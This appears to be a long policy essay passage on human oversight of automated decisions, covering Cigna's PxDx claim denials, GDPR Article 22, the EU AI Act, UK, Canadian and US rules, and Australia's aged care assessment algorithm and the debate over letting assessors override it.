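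At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken her roughly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

If those reports are right, the process did not meet the conditions on knowledge and time. The doctors had the formal authority to approve claims, and the reports don't suggest that Cigna punished anyone for doing so. But the company sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and a doctor who stopped to open files would have cleared fewer.

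Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a US$350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although doctors document a deficiency by testing for it. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. His appeal to Cigna had put the case before a person but had not corrected the absurd result. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

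Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the check happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that it pays 94% of the claims automatically. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and a patient who used a provider in Cigna's network should not get a bill. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna also said that its medical directors review the mismatched claims individually, with at most 50 sent to a doctor at a time.

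Some of this is a fair defence of the software. Alan Muney, who led the design of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim could cost more than paying it, so Cigna had previously paid such claims without review. Matching codes may well give the right answer most of the time. But the 94% figure concerns claims that no doctor needed to see, while the complaint is about the rest. For those, a limit of 50 claims per batch does not show how long anyone spent reviewing them. Cigna could have sent refusals labelled as automatic, with an easy way to correct the code, but its plans promised a decision by a doctor.

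Patients sued Cigna over that promise in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which of their claims could go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The judge disagreed, finding that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

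The patients lost on other points. Cigna produced a sworn statement that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The three had no evidence to the contrary, so they could not sue over the method. None of the six had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The judge let them try again.

Only two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, were left when they and Cigna filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August. Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided how long the doctors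 spent on a claim.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises, and benefit agencies normally need the third. Under the first two exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, which the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted to mean at least the same three rights.

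Article 22 therefore secures a review, but it does not give caseworkers a general power to override decisions or require anyone to monitor the program from day to day. National data protection authorities can ban unlawful processing, but they are outside the agency.

The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to put a person somewhere in the process. European regulators tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance that a token human does not count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Going by ProPublica's account, a PxDx refusal would easily fail that test.

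The Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no recourse, because the bureau would deny having decided anything and the lender would be unable to explain the score. A similar argument could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score, but the court did not say how often staff must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. The EDPS suggests treating a system as automated by default wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

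A second case, decided in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. For the Robodebt claimant who started work in January, the most useful information in the letter would have been that the debt was zero when calculated from fortnightly earnings instead of the average. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

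The right to this explanation still depends largely on the decision being automated. The explanation also does not change the decision, which stands until somebody reviews it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the change would abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. National governments seem to have rejected the change. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, found that it had apparently been dropped from the governments' compromise text. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the position's GDPR amendments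 and includes none to Article 22. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

### The stop button and its postponement

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the conditions for real oversight. Article 14 obliges companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it), disregard or reverse a result, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 obliges organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives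 a person harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's part in it and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, this right covers decisions that an official made with the system's help.

The Act provides for override, a power to stop the system and an explanation. It doesn't give the person affected a right to have a human decide the case again. For that, she has to rely on the GDPR or national law. The Act also doesn't specify how much time the overseer must have, although "support" could arguably include time.

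High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and pricing health insurance. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but that June the EU postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right in Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so claimants will probably have to wait for it too.

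Many of the systems that have done the most harm may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Dividing an annual income by 26 is such a rule, and the PxDx list of matching codes probably is too. An agency could therefore run a system like Robodebt in 2028 without having to provide a stop button.

### Britain and Canada

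The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they would normally cover a disability claim but might not cover a decision based only on income.

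A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, which the Act defines only loosely. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. Those regulations could help by requiring that reviewers have the time and information they need, but they could also approve something close to PxDx. For now the Act secures review and some information. It does not require a caseworker to have an override where the software decides alone, and it leaves it to the regulator and the courts to stop a system.

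Canada's federal government sorts automated systems by how much harm they could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to software that helps officials decide or replaces them, including software based on simple rules. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, from effects that are minor and easy to reverse to effects that are severe and permanent. The software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Departments must also monitor results, explain decisions in more detail as the level rises, and tell people how to challenge them.

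The directive covers more of the five powers than most laws do, though it has no equivalent of the AI Act's stop button. It is weakest against small errors. An underpayment of a few dollars is easy to reverse, so a program that makes this error would probably rank low and could repeat it a million times without an official taking part in any of the decisions. Only the monitoring would catch it. The directive is also an internal government instruction and does not bind the provinces, which run most welfare programmes.

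### Federal memos and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general statute like the GDPR. The main guidance to federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the people who run them, provide for human oversight, and offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

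On its face, the memorandum provides for oversight, review and a power to stop. It is weaker on explanation because it omits the 2024 version's requirement to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. People who don't know AI was involved are less likely to ask for a review. Claimants generally cannot sue to enforce such a memorandum, and it would not have covered the Michigan or Arkansas systems, which state agencies ran.

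State laws are narrower but have more force. Under the California statute at issue in the Cigna case, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. An amendment in force since January 2025 expressly bars AI tools from making that refusal. This is stronger than an override, because there is no refusal until a professional makes one. Cigna argued that the federal law on workplace benefit plans displaced the statute, but the judge held that states may regulate insurance in this way. The California law also requires insurers to give reasons, but it does not make anyone at the insurer responsible for watching for patterns or switching the software off. Michigan's ban on fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer similarly protects individual cases but does little to reveal a fault that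 affects thousands of them.

### A letter that nobody decided

All these rights assume that somebody has made a decision. That assumption became a problem in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax office official entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, to settle his tax debt. He paid, but the office later said that the letter was a mistake and that it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest.

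Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had not considered whether to waive the interest, so nobody had made the decision that the letter expressed. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to how agencies now work, and that it would be wrong to let an agency disown a letter that any reader would take to be its decision.

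The majority's reasoning is easier to accept for one faulty template than for software designed to decide thousands of claims. It lets an agency refuse to honour an error in a citizen's favour. It could also leave someone who receives a harmful automated letter with no "decision" to challenge in court, at least under the federal statute that makes decisions the usual subject of judicial review.

Statutes that attribute the computer's decision to a minister or senior official avoid the problem and make review possible, but they do not require the official to have seen the case, to understand how the software reached its result, or to have any power to change it. From December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computers make or substantially assist. These general descriptions will not tell a claimant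 why her own payment stopped.

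## A system without an override: aged care assessment in Australia

Older Australians need an assessment to get government-funded help at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire linked to two algorithms. The software determines whether the person qualifies for continuing home support, how much money they get and how urgent their case is. A second official, the assessment delegate, then issues the decision. Since a new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025, neither official has been able to change these results, even when both consider them clinically wrong.

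Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, has presented the delegate as a human check on the process, saying in a radio interview on 2 July that a "second human being" has to sign off on the result (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). But a delegate who disagrees with the funding level cannot approve a different one.

About 1.1 million people get aged care through the home support system, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that on 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had continuing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help.

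### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home, the main programme, has eight funding levels. The Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts level 1 at A$10,731 a year and level 8 at A$78,106. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level. If an hour of help costs A$100, they lose roughly one to four hours of help a week.

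The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing described how the classification algorithm works in internal papers that it later released under freedom of information law. The algorithm first uses the assessor's answers to identify what the person can do. It then accounts for how well the person's needs are already met. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's case more complex than those of others with similar abilities and a similar amount of help.

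Suppose two women both struggle to shower, but one lives with a husband who helps her and the other lives alone. The first layer treats them alike, but the second separates them. If the woman who lives alone is also losing her memory, the third layer may separate them further.

The third layer uses regression equations, which weight and add up facts about a person, as Australia's jobseeker tool does. In October 2025 a department official wrote that the Aged Care Rules, the regulations under the new Act, spell out the first two layers but leave out these equations. Anyone with the Rules and a completed form could therefore follow only part of the calculation.

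Ideally, the developers of such a tool would assess many people, record the services they received, and check whether those services worked well for people with different needs. The Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had done this for the IAT. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support people would need. If those experts underestimated what people with dementia need, for example, an algorithm based on their estimates would do the same, and comparing its results with theirs would not reveal the mistake.

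According to the article, the IAT also includes 11 clinical tests, each with its own error rate, and those errors compound. If every test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only 57% of assessments. The real problem is probably smaller, because assessors use only the tests that a case calls for, and a slightly wrong score may not change a person's level. But without studies comparing the levels with what people turned out to need, nobody can tell how often these errors matter.

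A separate algorithm assigns the priority category, which affects how long people wait for their money. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and extensive needs but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint cannot show how the algorithm treats such patients in general, but the government has also had doubts about this part of the tool. In June 2026 it gave people with motor neurone disease priority access, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. That month Rae said he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities and had ordered a three-month review, according to a Department of Health, Disability and Ageing transcript.

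### How the department narrowed the override

The department planned to tell assessors about the new limits on 31 October 2025, the day before the Act began. A revised manual allowed overrides only for residential care and for short-term services, such as restorative care, end-of-life care and transition care. Assessors recommending ongoing help at home had to accept the level the software produced. In the department's example, they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4.

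The department called this a clarification. But its staff drafted answers to likely questions, including how anyone would know that the algorithm was right, given that the department was "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer cited the 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm, the assessors' skill in completing the questionnaire, and the department's plans to monitor and update the algorithm, but gave no error rate. The draft answers also said that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, although they could choose culturally appropriate tests.

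The department gave a legal reason for the limits. Under section 78 of the Act, delegates must classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. The department told assessors that section 81-10 of the Rules defines each level so strictly that a delegate cannot approve a different one. If that is correct, an official who changed a level would be breaking the law, even if the change was sensible. But the department had created this legal framework itself, so its argument does not justify denying assessors the power to change a level.

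The argument also has a gap, because the third layer's equations affect the result but are missing from the Rules that supposedly determine it. This may be lawful if the Rules refer to the calculation without printing it, but delegates still had to treat the formula as binding when the people it affected could not read it. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, described her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

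The override function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for residential and short-term care, and anyone who used it had to enter a reason. From 1 November the department planned to monitor overrides regularly. If an organisation's assessors went outside the guidance, the department would raise this with the organisation as part of managing its contract, though it promised to be supportive while people adjusted. These contracts matter to the organisations because they run for five years and are worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to the national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The department invited feedback, but it planned to respond to forbidden overrides by getting assessors to follow the guidance, when it could also have treated each one as a report of a possible fault in the algorithm.

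US immigration officials restricted a similar choice by changing the software's advice. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation. Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had altered the program the year before so that it no longer recommended release, although officers could still release people. An official's power to override is therefore weak protection if managers can quietly remove an option from the software. Someone who oversees the whole system has to watch for such changes.

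### Twenty-two thousand trial assessments

The department's main defence is that people with similar needs should get similar funding, whoever assesses them. It also argues that aged care money is limited and that a standard method shares it more fairly. Rae has denied that the aim was to save money. In March, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), he said that people now waited less than a month for an assessment. The audit office gives an average of 53.5 days in October 2025, excluding hospital assessments, though the two figures may not cover the same cases. A real reduction in waiting times would matter a great deal to people who need help, but it would not by itself justify the ban on overrides, since an agency can shorten the queue and still let assessors change a result.

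The software gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may enter different answers about the same person. The Council of Elders' *Meeting Communique* (2026), from a group of older people who advise the government, reported in February that inconsistent training was leading to differing assessments. It also mentioned limited access to clinical information. The council acknowledged that the earlier arrangements had been unfair too. Still, banning overrides does nothing to make assessors' answers more consistent, and could make them less so. An assessor who thinks a level is too low can no longer change it openly, but might go back and overstate the person's frailty.

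The 22,000 assessments are weaker evidence than they sound. They come from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, mainly to collect data for refining the classification system. The developers used these assessments to build the algorithm. To test it, they would have needed to run it on other people and compare the results with an independent judgement of those people's needs.

The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the pilot data. Taylor Fry considered whether the data were complete, reliable and representative enough to build a classification system, but did not review the modelling. Its opinion was mainly about running the system alongside ordinary funding assessments in 2024–25 without setting anyone's funding, which it considered a prudent first step. It wrote that whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision-maker was "out of scope". It also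 named the possibility of keeping a person in charge of the final decision as an important limitation of its opinion. The department therefore cannot use this review to justify removing a person's control over the final decision.

Taylor Fry also found some gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants (under about 660 people) completed the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression in old age, probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

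The department has since pointed to a larger body of evidence. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. These changes may well have improved it, but the number of assessments does not show how many ended at the right level. Aged Care Guide, an Australian information service, reports that a Senate hearing heard evidence that the department never trialled the algorithm before its rollout. The 22,000 trials do not contradict this, because they tested the IAT's questions and not the final formula.

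### What a reviewer can change

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. If someone finds an error in the assessment, a delegate can also request a correction within 42 days of the decision. Both routes can help a person whose assessor entered a wrong answer.

They offer much less to someone whose answers are all correct but whose level is absurd. If the Rules permit only the level that the software produces, as the department maintains, they presumably bind reviewers too. If the assessor had misunderstood how far a woman can walk, a reviewer could correct that answer and get a new level, but he could not accept every answer and still reject the level.

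Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and the remaining 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This is high, but so few people asked for a review that the figure is almost no guide to everyone else's decisions. It also does not separate assessors' mistakes from the algorithm's. If reviewers must accept the software's result once the answers are right, they would affirm decisions produced by a faulty formula, and some of the 92 could be absurd.

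Rae has defended the tool by pointing to the small number of requests for review. In Aged Care Insite's *Minister defends new aged care tool amid rising concerns*, he says that less than half a per cent of the 180,000 assessments since November had led to one. That is fewer than 900 people, consistent with the figure of about 800 in the Hindustan Times article. Many of the others may have been satisfied, but the article also points out that people often don't know the reasoning behind their score and can find the appeals process cumbersome and stressful. Someone who expected level 5 and got level 4 would struggle to tell whether the algorithm had made a mistake or her expectations were too high.

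### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) urged agencies to be willing to check automated decisions. It appeared in September, about two months before the aged care limits took effect. By the following April, the Ombudsman was looking into complaints about the IAT. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman was examining the complaints but not the algorithm itself, which critics found hard to understand. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible review.

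In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received wrong results.

The ombudsman could reach that conclusion without an error rate because his findings were about how the department ran the system. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts or verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The department's public statements implied that the trials and consultations had covered the current tool, when they had covered earlier versions and an earlier law. According to Social Mag, the department also made too little use of complaints to detect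 problems. These criticisms would apply even if the algorithm were highly accurate, and correcting the problems would not ensure that it gave people the right level.

Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not see how an assessor's answers produced a result. A year earlier, a department official had written that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the department had the equations and the public did not. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. He also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, which covered explaining automated decisions and having a body to audit them.

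In 2025 the department assured assessors that the removal of their override rested on clear legal guidance. Anderson's criticism of the legal work casts doubt on that explanation. He wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework". He nevertheless agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, so he wanted Parliament to change the law.

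Orange City Life went further than the investigation when it reported that many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate, because Anderson had not measured how many were. Critics may be right that the tool gives people too little. The Hindustan Times article suggests that the funding it allocates may be systematically lower than experts would recommend, and Aged Care Insite reported in April that hundreds of older people said they had been downgraded. But, as in Arkansas, a cut does not by itself prove an error. The case does not provide a reliable estimate of the software's accuracy, but it is strong evidence that an agency can remove human judgement without first checking whether its software can work without it.

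One of Anderson's ten recommendations was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. More help would be in nearly every applicant's interests, so Parliament would probably have to define the second ground more closely. The department noted the recommendation without accepting it and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

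### The Senate's bill and the government's alternative

By then, the Senate had voted for an override. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties had signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, had introduced a bill. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would let assessors change a result if their clinical judgement indicated it was inaccurate. It would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool had been used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek a reassessment. That right would help people who missed the 28-day deadline or never suspected an error.

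The bill had passed the Senate by early July 2026 despite opposition from the governing Labor party, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). It then stalled, and Aged Care Insite reports that Labor moved to shut down debate on it.

Rae promised his own mechanism, which will let an assessment organisation refer a case to the secretary of the department in exceptional circumstances, if it believes the tool has not catered properly for someone's needs. The government announced the details in October and expects referrals to start in January 2027.

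Under Ruston's bill, an assessor who had visited the person at home could change the level herself, whereas the government's plan requires her organisation to persuade the head of a department in Canberra. That could work for a few unusual cases, and a central office might notice a pattern in referrals from around the country that no single assessor would see. But a fault in the formula could affect thousands of people whose circumstances are not exceptional. Anderson doubted that this process would be enough.

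In November 2026 a Senate committee chaired by Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens published an interim report on Support at Home. It made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessment, before a person starts on the wrong level of help. Senators argued that the tools frequently underestimate what people need. Labor members reserved their views for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

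The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, due in the first half of 2027. The review could fill the gap in the evidence if clinicians visited a random sample of older people and chose a funding level for each without knowing which level the algorithm had assigned. If two clinicians saw each person separately, the review would also show how often clinicians disagree.

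## The arguments for a human power to override, and the objections

Australia's Senate and government both accept that someone should sometimes be able to override the aged care software, but they disagree about who and how often. The answer depends on what the power is for. If it exists to correct errors, an agency should withdraw it from officials who make more errors than they fix. Those errors would not be a good enough reason to withdraw it if the power exists to give people a fair hearing.

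### No rule fits every case

Aristotle gave the oldest version of this argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A law has to use general terms, which cannot be right for every case, so a lawmaker settles for what is right in the usual case. Aristotle thought the right decision in an unusual case is the one the lawmaker would have made if he had known about it. He called this equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone.

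The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why more careful drafting can't remove the problem. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is less clear about bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. A council that wanted a quiet park may never have considered how much quiet it would give up so that children could enjoy themselves. Hart's American critic Lon Fuller added that even apparently clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. A truck is a vehicle, but whether the rule stops local patriots from mounting a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial depends on what the rule is for.

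Applied to software, the argument starts from the premise that cases nobody foresaw will arise under any rule. In some of them, following the rule will defeat its purpose, as a literal reading of the Bologna law did when the surgeon drew blood. The software will apply the rule anyway, because it has no field for a fact nobody thought of. A result that defeats a rule's purpose should not stand, so someone needs the authority to set it aside.

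Software also hides the doubtful cases. A park keeper who sees the toy car can tell that the rule is unclear, but a program applies its programmer's definition of "vehicle".

English law already protects exceptions where Parliament has given an official discretion. Sales explains that the official may follow a general policy but must not "fetter" her discretion by refusing to listen to anyone with something new to say. He suggests that where exceptions are likely, the law may allow software only as an aid, for instance to flag cases for an official. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes a similar case about rules derived from data, and proposes judging such a rule by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm the decision could do.

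One objection is that an agency should improve the rule instead of letting officials override it. The agency can add a field for hospital stays after the first complaint from a mother at a hospital bedside, or train a model on thousands of past exceptions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that when data leave out something important, the remedy is to add it, and that correcting cases one at a time can delay this repair. He also points out that legislatures often choose a rule in order to make other facts irrelevant. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour, unlike an instruction to drive reasonably, makes the driver's skill irrelevant, and an official who took that skill into account would undermine the law.

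Better rules help with exceptions that recur. But a new field on the form comes too late for a mother whose payment stopped this week, and a model cannot learn an exception that has come up only twice in a million cases. A model can learn from past exceptions only if officials had the power to make them. Adding fields also has a limit, because even a form with 500 fields may leave out what a nurse notices in a patient's kitchen. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that relying too heavily on facts that can be quantified changes the nature of the decision itself.

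Huq's point about speed limits narrows the argument, however. It supports departing from a rule because of a fact that lawmakers overlooked, but not because of one that they considered and excluded. Somebody deliberately set the income limit that rules out the claimant who earns a dollar too much, but probably nobody considered a case like that of the mother at the bedside.

### When overrides remove more errors than they add

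People and software tend to make different kinds of errors. Software can miss a fact that the form has no field for, while an official may be tired or prejudiced, or may make arithmetic mistakes. An official who knows the case can therefore catch some of the software's errors. But giving her the power to override may not reduce the total number of errors, because she may also change correct results.

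Let e be the software's error rate, d the share of its errors that officials catch and put right, and f the share of its correct results that they wrongly change. After the officials have finished, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

This is lower than e only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

If the software gets 2% of 100,000 decisions wrong and officials catch half of the errors, they correct 1,000 decisions. But they may also wrongly change some of the 98,000 correct decisions. If they do this to more than about 1% of them, they add more errors than they remove. At 3%, they add 2,940 errors while removing 1,000.

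The condition gets harder to meet as software improves. If the software's error rate is 0.5% and officials still catch half of the errors, f must stay below about 0.25%. On this argument, an agency with very accurate software therefore has little reason to have officials reconsider every case.

Huq doubts that officials meet the condition even with ordinary software. He cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate, though values of d and f measured in one kind of work may not apply to another. He also objects to letting only people who lose ask for a human decision. Some of them were correctly refused and will give false information, and a reviewer cannot easily tell them from people with a genuine grievance.

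Wealth can also affect who appeals. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq's essay for general readers in Psyche, discusses the International Baccalaureate, a school qualification whose organisers cancelled exams in 2020 and estimated grades for 175,000 students. If better-off families were more likely to appeal, individual appeals would raise their children's grades, including some that were already right, and leave errors in other students' grades uncorrected.

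An agency can make overrides more likely to reduce errors by choosing which cases officials reconsider. Suppose officials look only at cases where someone has named a specific fact that the software lacked, and that 20% of those results are wrong. If officials correct half of the errors, overrides reduce the total as long as officials wrongly overturn less than 12.5% of the correct results. Caseworkers and auditors should also be able to send cases for reconsideration, so that the choice doesn't depend on who is able to complain.

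All this treats every error as equally bad. Let M be the harm from leaving one of the software's errors in place and W the harm from one false override. Overrides then reduce total harm only if

f < [e × d / (1 − e)] × (M / W).

Suppose software wrongly refuses help to people who cannot wash or eat alone, while a false override gives someone a few hours of help she could manage without. If the first error is ten times as harmful as the second, the limit on f in the original example rises from about 1% to about 10%. If the false override is instead ten times as harmful, the limit falls to about 0.1%. This could happen in a bail case, where overriding a correct result may release someone who then commits a violent crime.

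Huq suspects that people who want a human decision overlook the second kind of harm, which is that money given to someone who doesn't qualify could have gone to someone who does. The Australian department makes the same point in its case for a standard aged care tool. But the severity of the harm to each person also matters. Where the budget is fixed, an extra hour of care for one person may make many others each wait slightly longer, which is bad but not as bad as one person going without food.

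The formula also needs care when there are more than two possible results. An assessor might rightly reject level 3 but choose level 5 when the correct level is 4. By a simple count she has replaced one error with another, although she may have left the person better off.

### A hearing from someone who can change the result

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance as a result. Huq takes her story from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. The mistake was discovered only because a conscientious official looked into it. Many people would think Taylor should have had someone to tell about the mistake, even if such checks were nearly always right.

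*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) gives this intuition a legal basis. When the state takes away something important, it owes the person notice, reasons and a chance to answer. That chance is worth little unless whoever hears the answer can act on it. A program can't respond to a fact it has no way to take in, and an official without the authority to change the result can't help. So the state owes the person a hearing from someone who has that authority. This argument doesn't depend on the program's error rate, just as a defendant's right to a trial doesn't depend on how often the police arrest the right person.

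Citron argues that automation weakens two traditional safeguards in American agencies. Agencies gave people notice and a hearing when deciding individual cases, and let the public comment before making general rules. Software can decide cases and make rules at once without either safeguard, because programmers change rules as they translate them into code and the code is then applied to each case.

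A hearing does not solve this if the hearing officer presumes that the computer is right. An expert could explain how the program went wrong, but before requiring more procedure, American courts weigh its cost to the government against the person's interest and the likely reduction in errors (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, 1976). If an expert would charge US$100,000 to work out the program's logic and the claimant stands to lose US$3,000, a court is unlikely to order the expense. If the same fault costs 5,000 people US$3,000 each, they lose US$15 million in total, but a court that considers one claimant at a time will never weigh that total against the expert's fee. Citron therefore also wants agencies to investigate and test their own systems.

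Sales adds that a hearing has value even when it doesn't improve the result, because it lets a person explain herself to someone who can understand what the decision means to her. He cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler finding that people who think a procedure was fair tend to be more willing to accept the decision and obey the law. Huq notes that later work has challenged the evidence on compliance.

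Huq denies that any of this creates a right to a human decision. A person in a crowded benefits office may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings and rank her in a few minutes, and might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. An untrained defendant can find court procedure as baffling as an algorithm. Huq also argues that if people really want mercy, they have no right to it.

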